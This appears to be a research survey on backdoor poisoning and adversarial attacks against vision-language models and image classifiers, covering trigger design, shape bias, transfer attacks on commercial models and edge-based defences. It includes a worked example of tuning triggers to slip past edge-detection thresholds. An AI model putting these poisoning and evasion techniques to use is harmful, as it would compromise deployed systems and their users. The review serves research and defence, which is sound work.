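When the poisoned examples had a trigger in both the text and the image, the models mostly learned the text. After training on a word combined with a noise patch, LLaVA refused 100% of inputs with both parts or the word alone, and none with the patch alone. The benchmark paper concludes that text overwhelms images. However, the comparison favours text, because the patch had also failed at this poisoning rate when it was the only trigger in training, and none of the combined triggers used the whole-image cartoon, which had worked well.

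The models can learn to use the image part of the trigger if training requires it. The researchers added training examples that paired only one part of the trigger with a normal answer. When the patch was optimised in advance, LLaVA's refusal rate with the text alone then fell to 9.3%, while the rate with both parts stayed at 98.8%. With the plain noise patch, the text alone still led to refusals 79.1% of the time. The model apparently learned to use the patch only when it was distinctive enough.

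### Triggers that work on unfamiliar images

An attacker may not know what kind of pictures or questions the victim will use. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift* (Liang, Liang et al., CVPR 2025) simulates this by using an image generator to repaint the attacker's training pictures in an expressionist or realistic style, and language models to shorten or expand the questions and answers. The experiments mainly test the VLM OpenFlamingo on captioning, with "banana" as the attacker's target.

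Researchers found that a backdoor carries over to new domains better if the trigger is distinctive and doesn't depend on a particular kind of image or model. The model also has to favour the trigger over the picture's content, since the two compete to determine the answer. Their attack therefore places coloured patches on the parts of the image that most influence the model, and adds symbols to the text. Its average score for carrying over to new domains was 0.68, where 1 means no loss, compared with 0.32 for an ordinary patch.

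The attack changes the patch's position and adds a text trigger at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped most. Covering the most important region also hides part of the object, which weakens the competing content whatever the patch looks like. As in *BackdoorVLM*, rare text was very effective. With 0.5% of the examples poisoned, a six-character trigger made of special symbols had an ASR of over 99%, compared with only 4.8% for an ordinary six-character trigger. Liang and colleagues think this is because such symbols are rare in the training data.

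### An ordinary object as the trigger

The trigger can also be something already in the photograph, such as a dog. Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, planted backdoors of this kind in BLIP-2, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They attached a small classifier to the VLM's vision encoder and trained it on CLIP's outputs to score how strongly each training image showed the chosen concept. They then inserted a fixed phrase into the captions of images that scored above a threshold, leaving the images and all other captions unchanged. The backdoored model added the phrase when the concept appeared in an image.

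They also made models misname an object that was missing from the poisoned training data. During training, they attached a temporary branch whose internal values each stood for a named concept. They identified the concepts that contributed most to the word "cat", trained the model to suppress them and then removed the branch. The model then called cats dogs.

Shen and colleagues report high attack success rates for both methods, with a moderate loss of quality on ordinary inputs. Because neither method alters the pixels, a defence that cleans suspicious patterns out of incoming images has nothing to remove.

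These triggers come closest to shape in the sense of "shape bias", since a dog has a characteristic outline. But a dog also has fur, typical colours and typical surroundings, and the model could be responding to any of these. Cue-conflict images could test this directly. If a dog's outline filled with elephant skin still produced the planted phrase and an elephant's outline filled with dog fur did not, the backdoor would depend on shape. The result might differ between VLMs, because the vision encoder affects which training images count as showing a dog, and encoders differ in how much they rely on shape.

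## Does a stronger shape bias make a model harder to fool?

A stronger shape bias probably doesn't make a model harder to fool by itself. Image classifiers with a strong shape bias are often more robust, but the training that produced the bias usually explains the robustness better than the bias does. Nobody appears to have measured both shape bias and attack success on the same VLMs, so it is unknown whether shape bias protects them.

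Robustness can mean three things here. Robustness to natural corruption is accuracy on images degraded by noise, blur or bad weather. Robustness to style is accuracy on sketches, silhouettes and paintings, where an object keeps its outline but loses its usual surface. Robustness to adversarial perturbation is accuracy on images that an attacker has altered after searching for changes that cause errors. Every model is tested on the same corrupted or restyled images, but an attacker can make new ones for each model. A model can therefore do well on corruptions and styles and still fail under attack.

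### The case for shape bias

Geirhos and colleagues found that a network trained on repainted pictures had a much higher shape bias and was more robust to many corruptions, and they suggested that the two were linked. Noise and small perturbations disturb fine surface detail more than an outline that spans the picture, so a model that relies on outlines should be less affected by them.

Research on adversarial training seemed to support this. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of three CNNs: AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. Their adversarial training solves

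min over θ of the average of [ max over Δ of L(θ, x + Δ, y) ], with ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ 3

Here θ is the model's parameters, x an image, y its correct label and L the penalty for a wrong answer. For each image, the inner part searches for the small change Δ that increases the penalty most. The outer part then adjusts the parameters to reduce the penalty on the changed image. The size of the change, ‖Δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If the change is spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, a limit of 3 allows each value to change by about 2 steps out of 255.

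The three networks had an average shape bias of 25% after ordinary training and 67% after adversarial training. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, in percent. Its last four rows use only photographs that both versions classified correctly before they were altered.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Shape bias | 22 | 70 |
| Accuracy on ordinary photographs | 76 | 58 |
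| Accuracy under adversarial attack | 0.4 | 36 |
| Accuracy on corrupted photographs | 57 | 49 |
| Accuracy on repainted photographs | 11 | 16 |
| Accuracy on black-and-white versions | 17 | 54 |
| Accuracy on silhouettes | 4 | 22 |

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 did better under attack and on changes of style, but worse on corruptions. GoogLeNet also got worse on corruptions, while AlexNet improved from 35% to 45%. A large rise in shape bias therefore didn't generally make models more robust to corruptions, even in the study that established the link between shape bias and adversarial training.

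One early result links shape-focused training to resistance to attacks, even without adversarial training. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) reports that a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and repainted photographs was more accurate under attack than one trained on ordinary photographs alone. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method that searches step by step for harmful pixel changes. It seems to have used only three steps, so a stronger attack might have removed the advantage.

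For CLIP, the evidence concerns only noise. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues followed an open CLIP model through training and found that its texture bias and sensitivity to noise fell together, with a correlation of 0.62. Sensitivity to noise was more closely correlated (0.84) with how well the model's image similarities matched people's ratings of image quality. Texture bias was therefore only one of several things that changed along with noise sensitivity.

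### A training schedule modelled on infancy

The strongest evidence that a stronger shape bias makes a model harder to fool comes from a training method that imitates how human sight develops. Newborns have blurred vision, with weak contrast and little colour. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on pictures that start out this way and gradually become normal. They based the pace of each change on studies of people from birth to age 25. One epoch of training corresponds to one, two or four months of life, depending on the version.

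The contrast step had the largest effect. It splits an image into wave patterns and deletes every wave whose power is below a threshold

T = P · β(1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P is the power of the strongest wave in the image, t is the simulated age in months, and C is human contrast sensitivity at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant β sets the starting threshold, and λ sets how quickly it falls. In the main version, β is 0.0001, so a simulated newborn, with almost no contrast sensitivity, loses every wave whose power is less than about one ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's. The waves that remain mostly carry an object's overall structure, while the weak ones carry much of its texture.

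Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. The mildest version of the infant schedule raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. A balanced version raised shape bias to 83% but lowered accuracy by about 4 points. The strongest version reached a shape bias of 90%, which is within the human range.

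The schedule also improved shape recognition, not just the preference for shape. In IllusionBench scenes, whose parts form a large hidden shape, the strongest version trained on ImageNet identified 36% of the shapes. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified 9%, and one trained on repainted pictures identified 14%, despite its high shape bias.

The balanced version was also more robust to image corruption. At higher severity levels, it was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on noisy, blurred and weather-damaged pictures. It was three to four times as accurate on pictures with faults such as heavy compression and missing pixels.

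Under the strongest PGD attack, the network trained on the infant schedule was 39% accurate, compared with 11% for the ordinary network. Under a simpler, single-step attack, the figures were 40% and 17%. However, both attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about a quarter of one level on the usual 0–255 scale. The common limit of 8 levels is about 31 times larger. Saving the altered picture in an ordinary format that rounds to whole levels would erase a quarter-level change. The results show that the ordinary network is extremely fragile, but they don't show that the infant schedule protects against attacks of a realistic size.

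Lu and colleagues also report better resistance to "black-box attacks", but these add random noise without searching for a weakness, so they test robustness to corruption. The balanced version was about three times as accurate as the ordinary network when the noise turned random pixels black or white.

Lu and colleagues then compared the schedule with adversarial training at three perturbation limits, the largest 4/255. The adversarially trained networks resisted gradient-based attacks, and Lu and colleagues claim no advantage for the schedule there. The schedule did better on random noise and on most natural corruptions, though not on JPEG compression, and it needed less than a quarter of the computing time. They call it a competitive alternative to adversarial training, which is fair for corruptions but premature for attacks.

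The study gives some reason to think that shape bias and robustness are connected. Versions with more shape bias were mostly more robust, and the contrast step alone produced most of the increase in both. It gave a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for blur alone.

But the schedule also teaches a network to manage without weak, fine detail, which is what noise and small perturbations disturb, and this could produce the robustness directly. Lu and colleagues found that shape bias was lower when they showed the same degraded pictures in random order, but they didn't compare the robustness of the two networks. If the network trained on the shuffled pictures were just as robust, the degraded pictures would be responsible rather than the shape bias.

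### Shape bias without robustness

One direct test of the claim is to raise shape bias by a different method and see whether robustness improves too. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, did this with edge maps, black-and-white tracings of the contours in a photograph. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on 20 ImageNet classes. Most of the networks learned first from altered pictures, then from a mixture of these and ordinary photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean photographs.

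The table shows how many of 100 cue-conflict images each network classified by shape and by texture, the resulting shape bias, and the average accuracy on 15 kinds of corruption.

| Training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 22 | 64.7 |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 94 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75 | 62.0 |
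| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 93 | 71.6 |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63 | 79.0 |

Training on edge maps more than tripled the network's shape bias but made it slightly worse at handling corrupted images. The most robust network had the second-lowest shape bias. The ranking by shape bias depends on the measure, since edge maps produced more shape answers than repainted photographs but not a higher shape-bias ratio. The test was also small, at 100 images. Still, under either measure, the edge-map result doesn't appear to support the claim that a stronger shape bias makes a model more robust.

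Mummadi and colleagues conclude that repainting photographs works as strong data augmentation. Training on many versions of each picture that still resemble photographs teaches the network to handle varied appearances, and shape bias is a by-product. Repainting photographs in the style of other photographs worked nearly as well as using the style of paintings.

Another of their experiments suggests that ordinary networks already have the features they need. They took the network trained on ordinary photographs and adjusted only its normalisation parameters, a small set of numbers that rescale the signals between layers. Adjusting these on blurred pictures raised accuracy on blurred pictures from 43% to 77%. Adjusting them on repainted pictures raised the number of shape answers on a larger set of cue-conflict images from 63 to 130 out of 400. The network had therefore learned features that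 survive blur and features that follow shape, but gave both little weight. The adjustment requires examples of the corruption in advance, so it isn't a practical defence.

In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024) tested a wider range of training methods. They trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with each of 39 augmentations, such as rain, blur, rotation and colour changes, and tested each network on 17 sets of altered pictures. Five sets changed the style, and the other twelve mostly added noise or blur. Networks with a higher shape bias usually did better on the style sets and worse on the noise sets.

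The style result is partly circular, because one of the five style sets consists of the same cue-conflict images that Golpayegani and colleagues used to measure shape bias. The noise result does not have this problem, and it contradicts the idea that shape bias makes a network generally robust. Shifting the training photographs sideways raised accuracy from 43.0% to 46.8% on noise and from 28.9% to 33.2% on style. A shift changes neither an object's shape nor its texture, so augmentation can also help for other reasons.

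Neither of these studies ran adversarial attacks. They weaken the claim for natural corruptions and leave open whether shape bias helps against an attacker.

### Forty-eight versions of one network

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested 48 ResNet-50 models on corruptions, styles and attacks together. The models were trained only on ImageNet and differed only in training method. Using one architecture matters because a transformer may be both more shape-biased and more robust than a CNN for reasons unrelated to shape. Many correlations from earlier studies disappeared when the architecture was held constant.

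They measured each network's shape bias on cue-conflict images and its accuracy on ordinary photographs, corrupted photographs, pictures in other styles such as cartoons and sketches, and photographs altered by a PGD attack. Across the 48 networks, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell steadily as shape bias rose.

For the other tests, the pattern depended on whether the networks were adversarially trained. Among networks without adversarial training, shape bias correlated moderately with accuracy on other styles, but not significantly with robustness to corruptions or attacks. Among adversarially trained networks, accuracy rose with shape bias and then fell. For both styles and attacks, it peaked at a shape bias of about 50%.

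The peak may come from the size of the perturbations used in training rather than from a balance of shape and texture. The adversarially trained networks differed mainly in this size, and those trained on larger perturbations generally had more shape bias. Training on very small perturbations may leave a network vulnerable to the test attack, while training on very large ones reduces its accuracy too much. Together, these effects would produce the same peak even if shape bias had no effect.

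Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that none of the biases they tested, including shape bias, can explain by itself how well a network generalises. They say their collection of networks can neither prove nor rule out a causal role for shape bias.

### Why shape bias and robustness rise together

Adversarial training should raise both a network's robustness and its shape bias. Attacks on ImageNet classifiers tend to change the fine detail of a picture, and adversarial training teaches the network to ignore those changes. Texture also depends on fine detail, so the network responds less to texture too. That raises its shape bias even if, as Kim and colleagues found, it gets worse at recognising shapes.

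Chen and colleagues found signs of this inside the networks. Adversarial training made the filters in AlexNet's first layer visibly smoother, and a smooth filter averages out noise that changes from one pixel to the next. Average roughness, measured by how much neighbouring weights differ, fell from 110 to 64 in AlexNet and from 37 to 23 in GoogLeNet. In ResNet-50 it rose slightly, from 18 to 20, so smoother filters can't be the whole explanation. They also found that individual units in the adversarially trained networks were not strongly shape-biased and mostly detected simple features such as colours and basic patterns.

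If shape bias caused robustness to attacks, raising it without adversarial training should also make networks robust. One of Gavrikov and Keuper's networks, trained on repainted pictures, had a shape bias of 81%, but the networks that did best under attack were all adversarially trained. The network trained on repainted pictures also relied more on fine detail than its shape bias would suggest. When filters left only the coarse structure of the test photographs, it kept an average of 56% of its accuracy, compared with 63% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Across all the networks, those that did better on coarse pictures tended to be more robust to attacks.

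A network's ability to work without fine detail is therefore a more likely source of protection than shape bias. This would also explain why training on repainted pictures might help a little against a weak attack, since repainting makes fine detail a less reliable clue.

### Photographs that fool models without an attacker

Classifiers make confident errors on some ordinary, unaltered photographs. Researchers call these photographs natural adversarial examples, though they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. The standard collection, ImageNet-A, contains 7,500 photographs chosen because classifiers mislabeled them.

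Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, argue that texture bias explains these errors. They gave classifiers, mainly CNNs, 362,880 pictures of 56 kinds of texture, such as striped or honeycombed, and recorded which objects the classifiers named for each texture. To find the texture in a photograph, they compared the classifier's probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes with those each texture usually produced, and chose the closest match.

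More than 90% of the ImageNet-A photographs lacked the texture most common for their true class. In up to 60%, the texture was typical of the class the classifier wrongly chose, not of the true class. For example, ResNet-50 labelled several unrelated objects with honeycomb-like surfaces as honeycombs.

The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method infers the texture from the classifier's own output. If a network misclassifies a photograph as "honeycomb" for any reason, its probabilities will resemble those that honeycomb textures produce, and the method will tend to report such a texture. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that classifiers got wrong, so many mismatches between the reported texture and the true class are to be expected. Hoak and colleagues checked the method with ten graduate students, who chose the same texture as the method from four options in 61%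 of cases, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. But the students saw ordinary ImageNet photographs, not ones from ImageNet-A.

Studies disagree on whether shape-focused training helps on these photographs. *Robustifying Deep Vision Models Through Shape Sensitization* (2022) reports a large gain on ImageNet-A from an augmentation designed to make networks more sensitive to shape. However, among Gavrikov and Keuper's 48 networks, only strongly texture-biased ones improved much, and the best had a shape bias of 17%. That network was trained with a modern recipe, which could explain its success regardless of its bias.

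The problem also affects VLMs. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested them on naturally difficult images in classification, segmentation and question answering. Adversarial training and removing selected attention heads (small units that combine information from different parts of the input) improved robustness, but often reduced performance elsewhere.

### Transfer attacks on commercial vision-language models

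A stronger shape bias does not seem to give a model strong protection against being fooled. Gavrikov and colleagues found that VLMs usually have a much stronger shape bias than ordinary CNNs, but *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) showed that several leading VLMs were still fairly easy to fool.

Their attack alters one picture so that a model describes a different, target picture. The researchers couldn't see inside the commercial models, so they built the attack on three open CLIP encoders. Each step takes a random crop of the altered picture, enlarges it and changes its pixels to increase

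the average over the encoders f of cos( f(crop of x + δ), f(target) ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where x is the original picture, δ is the perturbation and ε is the pixel limit. The crops overlap, so over many steps each region of the picture gains details that the encoders associate with the target. When Li and colleagues matched whole pictures instead, the altered picture became even more similar to the target according to the open encoders, but the attack rarely worked on commercial models. The perturbation had probably become too specific to the open encoders.

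They tested the attack on 100 photographs. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in percent at three pixel limits.

| | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 82 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 | 46 | 78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 5 | 29 |

At 16 steps, the ASR was also 95% on GPT-4.5 and 94% on o1, which reasons at length before it answers. The ASR was only 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Li and colleagues suggest that extended reasoning doesn't help because it works only on text, while the part of the model that processes images stays much the same.

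The definition of success was lenient. The commercial model described both the altered picture and the target, and the attack counted as a success if the automatic similarity score for the two descriptions was at least moderate. GPT-4o's description of the altered picture contained all the keywords people had chosen for the target in only 13% of cases, and at least a quarter of them in 82%.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) describes a successor to this attack that also works on newer models, with attack success rates of 60% on GPT-6 Astra, 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Earlier attacks reached at most 45% on the two GPT models but up to 87% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. These results reverse the ranking of the companies' models in the 2025 study, where Claude models were the most resistant.

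Other 2026 results are mixed. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that an older method, VT-Attack, succeeded about as often on GPT-5.4 (63.7%) as on GPT-4o (64.3%). *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found that newer small models were harder to fool. One attack that altered both pictures and captions had an ASR of about 69% on GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, compared with 47% on GPT-5 mini and 33% on GPT-5 nano. The studies define success differently, so their percentages cannot be compared.

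*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows that such attacks can also work through the models' ordinary browser interfaces. In one example, GPT, Gemini and Claude models all described an altered picture of a pizza in terms of elephants. These are selected examples, so we can't tell from them how often the attack works.

A moderate preference for shape is not enough to stop these attacks, but the results don't show that shape bias is useless. None of the attack studies reports the shape bias of the commercial models, so a more shape-biased model might have resisted better. The models' similarity to CLIP could also explain differences in resistance, since Li and colleagues built their perturbations on CLIP encoders.

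Shape recognition might even help this kind of attack. The encoder with the largest patches produced perturbations with a clearer overall structure, and the attack worked far less well without combining encoders. If the perturbation contains faint outlines of the target, a model that recognizes outlines well might be more sensitive to them, but nobody has tested this.

### The study that is missing

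The closest existing work compares shape bias with robustness to corruption. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) tested CNNs, transformers and VLMs, and found that how well a model performs when either shape or texture is missing predicts its general robustness better than shape bias does. That fits the evidence from classifiers, but a model's resistance to blur or noise is weak evidence of its resistance to an attacker.

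To test the claim on VLMs, researchers would need models that differ in their use of shape and in as little else as possible. They could copy one CLIP encoder and train each copy differently. They could train one copy further on ImageNet labels, which weakens CLIP's shape bias, and another with CLIP's own image-text method, which preserved the bias in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024). Other copies could train on repainted pictures or follow the infant schedule. The researchers would then connect each copy to the same language model through its own newly trained connector.

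A test of this question would measure each model's sensitivity to shape and to texture separately, along with its accuracy on ordinary pictures and on pictures without fine detail. It would use the same corruptions and style changes for every VLM. The attacker should have full access to each model, because the success of transferred attacks depends partly on how similar the models are. The attacks should be run at several limits on how much each pixel can change, and compared with random noise of the same size to show how much of the damage comes from the attacker's search. A separate test would cover transfer attacks and record how similar each encoder is to the ones the attacker used.

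If sensitivity to shape protects a VLM, then among copies with equal texture sensitivity and ordinary accuracy, those more sensitive to shape should resist attacks better. If the protection instead comes from ignoring fine detail, resistance should rise with accuracy on images without that detail. Adversarially trained encoders would need a separate analysis.

A quicker study could measure shape bias and attack success on existing commercial models, but it would need many of them. With ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The models would also differ in their training data, size and safeguards, so even a strong correlation would not show that shape bias caused the differences in attack success.

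## Does making a model work from edges protect it?

Making an image classifier work from edges protects it against small perturbations and faint backdoor triggers, but lowers clean accuracy by about 4 to 13 percentage points. This should give little protection against a trigger with strong edges. The main evidence comes from two early studies of classifiers, neither of which tested a VLM.

An edge-based defence removes most of the texture before the image reaches the network, whereas training on repainted pictures leaves the network able to use texture.

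### How EdgeNetRob and EdgeGANRob work

Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Can Shape Structure Features Improve Model Robustness under Diverse Adversarial Settings?*, built two such defences. Both start by turning the image into an edge map. EdgeNetRob then trains an ordinary classifier on the edge maps:

minimise over θ the average of L(f_θ(e(x)), y)

Here x is an image, y its correct label, e(x) its edge map, f_θ the classifier with parameters θ, and L the penalty for a wrong answer.

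The edge detector is itself a possible target, so Sun and colleagues built a hardened version of Canny, a standard hand-designed detector. Their Robust Canny has six steps:

1. Blur the image to average out noise.
2. Calculate the gradient at each pixel, which is how sharply brightness changes there and in which direction.
3. Set every gradient below a fixed level to zero.
4. Thin each edge to a line by keeping only the pixels where the gradient peaks.
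5. Use two thresholds to sort the remaining pixels into strong, weak and non-edge.
6. Keep the strong pixels, and any weak pixels that connect to them.

Ordinary Canny lacks the third step. On Fashion MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, a 40-step PGD attack cut EdgeNetRob's accuracy from 88.3% to 40.0% with ordinary Canny and from 87.0% to 76.8% with Robust Canny. With RCF, a neural network that detects edges, accuracy fell from 90.2% to 0.2%.

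EdgeGANRob places an image generator between the edge detector and the classifier. The generator learns to add colour and texture to edge maps, while a second network learns to tell the generated images from real photographs, which pushes the generator towards realistic results. EdgeGANRob then trains the generator and the classifier together. The new texture is a guess based on the edges, so the generator can make the edge map easier to classify but cannot recover what the detector discarded.

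### Results against small perturbations

Edge detectors contain yes-or-no steps that give an attacker no gradient to follow, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes classifiers that resisted standard attacks for this reason after researchers put an extra network in front of them. To get usable gradients from an edge detector, Sun and colleagues used a smooth approximation of it. They also ran an attack that needs no gradients, and both defences did better against it than adversarial training.

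The table gives percent accuracy on clean images and then under the 40-step attack. The attack could change each pixel by at most 25/255 on Fashion MNIST, 8/255 on CelebA (photographs of faces) and CIFAR-10, and 4/255 on the two ImageNet sets.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | EdgeNetRob | EdgeGANRob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 93 / 0 | 87 / 73 | 87 / 77 | 87 / 73 |
| CelebA | 98 / 0 | 93 / 81 | 95 / 83 | 96 / 85 |
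| CIFAR-10 | 92 / 0 | 77 / 44 | 79 / 33 | 76 / 37 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 59 / 0 | 48 / 22 | 48 / 20 | 44 / 14 |
| ImageNet | 76 / 0 | 55 / 30 | 64 / 23 | not tested |

On clothing and faces, where the edges are clear, both defences matched or slightly beat adversarial training. On more varied photographs they were less robust, although EdgeNetRob kept more clean accuracy on ImageNet. Repainting noticeably improved clean accuracy only on faces and reduced it on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

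For the last three datasets, Sun and colleagues combined the hand-designed Robust Canny edges with the output of a small CNN that also extracts edges. They did this because Robust Canny alone gave only 67.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. By itself, the CNN gave 87.1% on clean images and 0.8% under attack. These figures are close to an ordinary network's, so the CNN probably lets texture through as well.

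The figures for photographs may also be too high. EdgeNetRob's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 31.2% after 10 attack steps to 22.7% after 40, while the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell only from 30.5% to 30.2%. A longer attack would probably have lowered EdgeNetRob's accuracy further.

### Results on corrupted images and backdoors

The only distribution shift in the study was corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. EdgeNetRob raised accuracy on corrupted images from 67.2% to 71.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.3% to 25.1% on ImageNet. It made almost no difference on Fashion MNIST and lowered accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 27.4% to 22.6%. These mixed results fit Mummadi and colleagues' finding that training on edge maps raised shape bias without making a network more robust to corruption.

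For backdoors, Sun and colleagues poisoned 5% to 20% of the training data and compared their defences with Spectral Signature, a method that uses unusual statistics to identify poisoned examples. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) followed by clean accuracy, both in percent, when the trigger is a small pattern.

| | No defence | Spectral Signature | EdgeNetRob | EdgeGANRob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
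| Fashion MNIST | 95 / 87 | 52 / 86 | 3 / 82 | 1 / 89 |
| CelebA | 97 / 98 | 54 / 98 | 13 / 93 | 3 / 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99 / 92 | 10 / 92 | 10 / 77 | 3 / 75 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 96 / 55 | 68 / 56 | 56 / 43 | 44 / 41 |

The edge-based defences nearly eliminated the backdoor on clothing and faces, but on Tiny ImageNet about half of the attacks still succeeded. On CIFAR-10, Spectral Signature did as well as EdgeNetRob without EdgeNetRob's 15-point loss of clean accuracy. Sun and colleagues say the edge detector only partially removes the triggers' effect. They took their triggers from earlier work, so these results don't show how well the defences would work against a trigger designed to survive edge detection.

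### Shape Defense

*Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (Borji, 2020) describes two defenses that use edges. The first adds the edge map to the image as an extra channel, alongside red, green and blue, and trains the network adversarially. It calculates a fresh edge map for each new image. The second, which resembles EdgeGANRob, turns edge maps back into images before classifying them.

On CIFAR-10, adding edges to an adversarially trained network raised its accuracy from 45.0% to 66.1% under a 40-step attack with a pixel limit of 8. Accuracy on clean images rose from 80.7% to 83.4%, still below the 88.7% reached with ordinary training. Averaged over ten datasets, adding edges raised robustness to this type of attack by 28.8%.

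These figures probably overstate the protection. The attack changed the image and the edge channel as separate inputs, but the system then discarded the altered edge channel and calculated a new one, so part of the attack had no effect. When the system kept the altered edge channel, accuracy at the same limit was only 15.5%.

Borji also tried attacks adapted to the defence. He built a substitute that detects edges with a neural network, attacked it, and tested the altered pictures on a classifier that used Canny edges. On ten ImageNet classes, accuracy fell to 0.3% for the substitute and from 76.7% to 54.8% for the Canny classifier. He describes the Canny classifier as still largely robust, but transfer attacks like these are usually weaker than attacks on the system itself. Sun and colleagues attacked an ordinary Canny classifier directly and more than halved its accuracy on Fashion MNIST,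 though with a larger pixel limit.

In tests of 15 kinds of distortion on three datasets, the networks with edges did better than those without. The gains were largest for severe distortions and for pictures with little background clutter, such as icons.

The poisoning test used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Borji added a C-shaped mark to half of the 8s and relabelled them as 9s. The mark had 10/255 of the digits' intensity, so it was almost invisible. An ordinary network then classified nearly all marked 8s as 9s, while a network that used edge maps still recognised them as 8s because the edge detector had erased the mark. A test on Fashion MNIST gave similar results.

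But erasing the trigger doesn't correct the false labels. If a network trains on edge maps of this poisoned data, half of its 8s look like ordinary 8s labeled 9. It can't learn the backdoor, but it may become worse at telling 8s from 9s. Borji doesn't report how large this effect is.

The test also covered only one faint trigger. To defend against a visible patch, Borji relies on another step that removes the background. This assumes that the system can find the object, and it wouldn't help if the patch were on the object itself. He doesn't test attacks that change only edge pixels or alter the image's structure, which he leaves to future work.

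Borji later published the work at a NeurIPS 2021 workshop. Nobody appears to have published an attack built specifically against Shape Defense or Sun and colleagues' defences, but this is weak evidence that they are strong, since few researchers may have tried to break them.

### What a threshold keeps and what it discards

A small example shows why a faint mark disappears and a bold one doesn't. Take a flat grey area with a brightness of 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, and a simplified detector that looks only for changes from left to right. It first blurs each row, so that every pixel becomes half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. It then calculates

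G = 4 × (blurred value on the right − blurred value on the left)

and discards every pixel where G is below 100. The factor of 4 comes from the Sobel operator, which Robust Canny uses to calculate gradients and which adds up three rows with weights 1, 2 and 1.

If the trigger is random noise that changes each pixel by at most 8 steps, the values on the two sides of a pixel can differ by at most 12 after blurring. G therefore can't exceed 48, and the detector discards all of the noise.

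Now suppose the trigger consists of stripes four pixels wide, alternating between 50 and 200. At the border between two stripes, the blurred values are 50 on one side and 162.5 on the other, so G is 4 × 112.5 = 450. Every border appears as a line in the edge map.

An attacker who knows the threshold can use fainter stripes. For stripes of this width, G is three times the difference in brightness between them, so a difference of 34 is enough (G = 102). Stripes with brightness 83 and 117 change each pixel by only 17 steps. The edge map is black and white, so these faint stripes look exactly the same in it as the bold ones, and the classifier receives the trigger at full strength.

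An attacker can also target edges that are already close to the threshold. A soft edge with a brightness difference of 30 has G = 90, so the detector ignores it. Making the brighter side 2 steps brighter and the darker side 2 steps darker raises G to 102, and a new line appears. Changes of up to 8 steps per pixel can shift G by up to 48, which is enough to create or erase many edges with a G between about 52 and 148, but not to erase sharper ones.

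A full Canny detector uses two thresholds and keeps a weak line if it connects to a strong one. This creates a further weakness, because a trigger that touches an object's outline could be fainter than one standing alone and still survive.

Attacks seem to add false edges more easily than they remove real ones, at least when the detector is a neural network. *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection* (2019) found this in tests on one such detector. This helps an attacker who wants to plant a trigger.

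The defender can raise the threshold or blur the image more. Sun and colleagues found that both changes made the detector more robust but lowered clean accuracy, because they also erase useful detail.

### Which triggers should get through

The table applies the same reasoning to triggers from earlier sections. These are predictions, since neither study tested its defence on them.

| Trigger | What the edge map keeps | The defence should |
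|---|---|---|
| Faint noise or faint stripes over the whole image | Almost nothing in flat areas | Mostly block it |
| The same colour shift at every pixel | Almost nothing, because neighbouring pixels change equally | Block it |
| *Poison Ink*, a faint colour along the image's own edges | The edges, but not their colour | Probably block it |
| Bold stripes, triangles or lettering | Their outlines | Let it through |
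| A patch of very fine stripes | Perhaps only the patch's border | Let it through if the border is clear |
| An ordinary object, such as sunglasses | The object's outline | Let it through |

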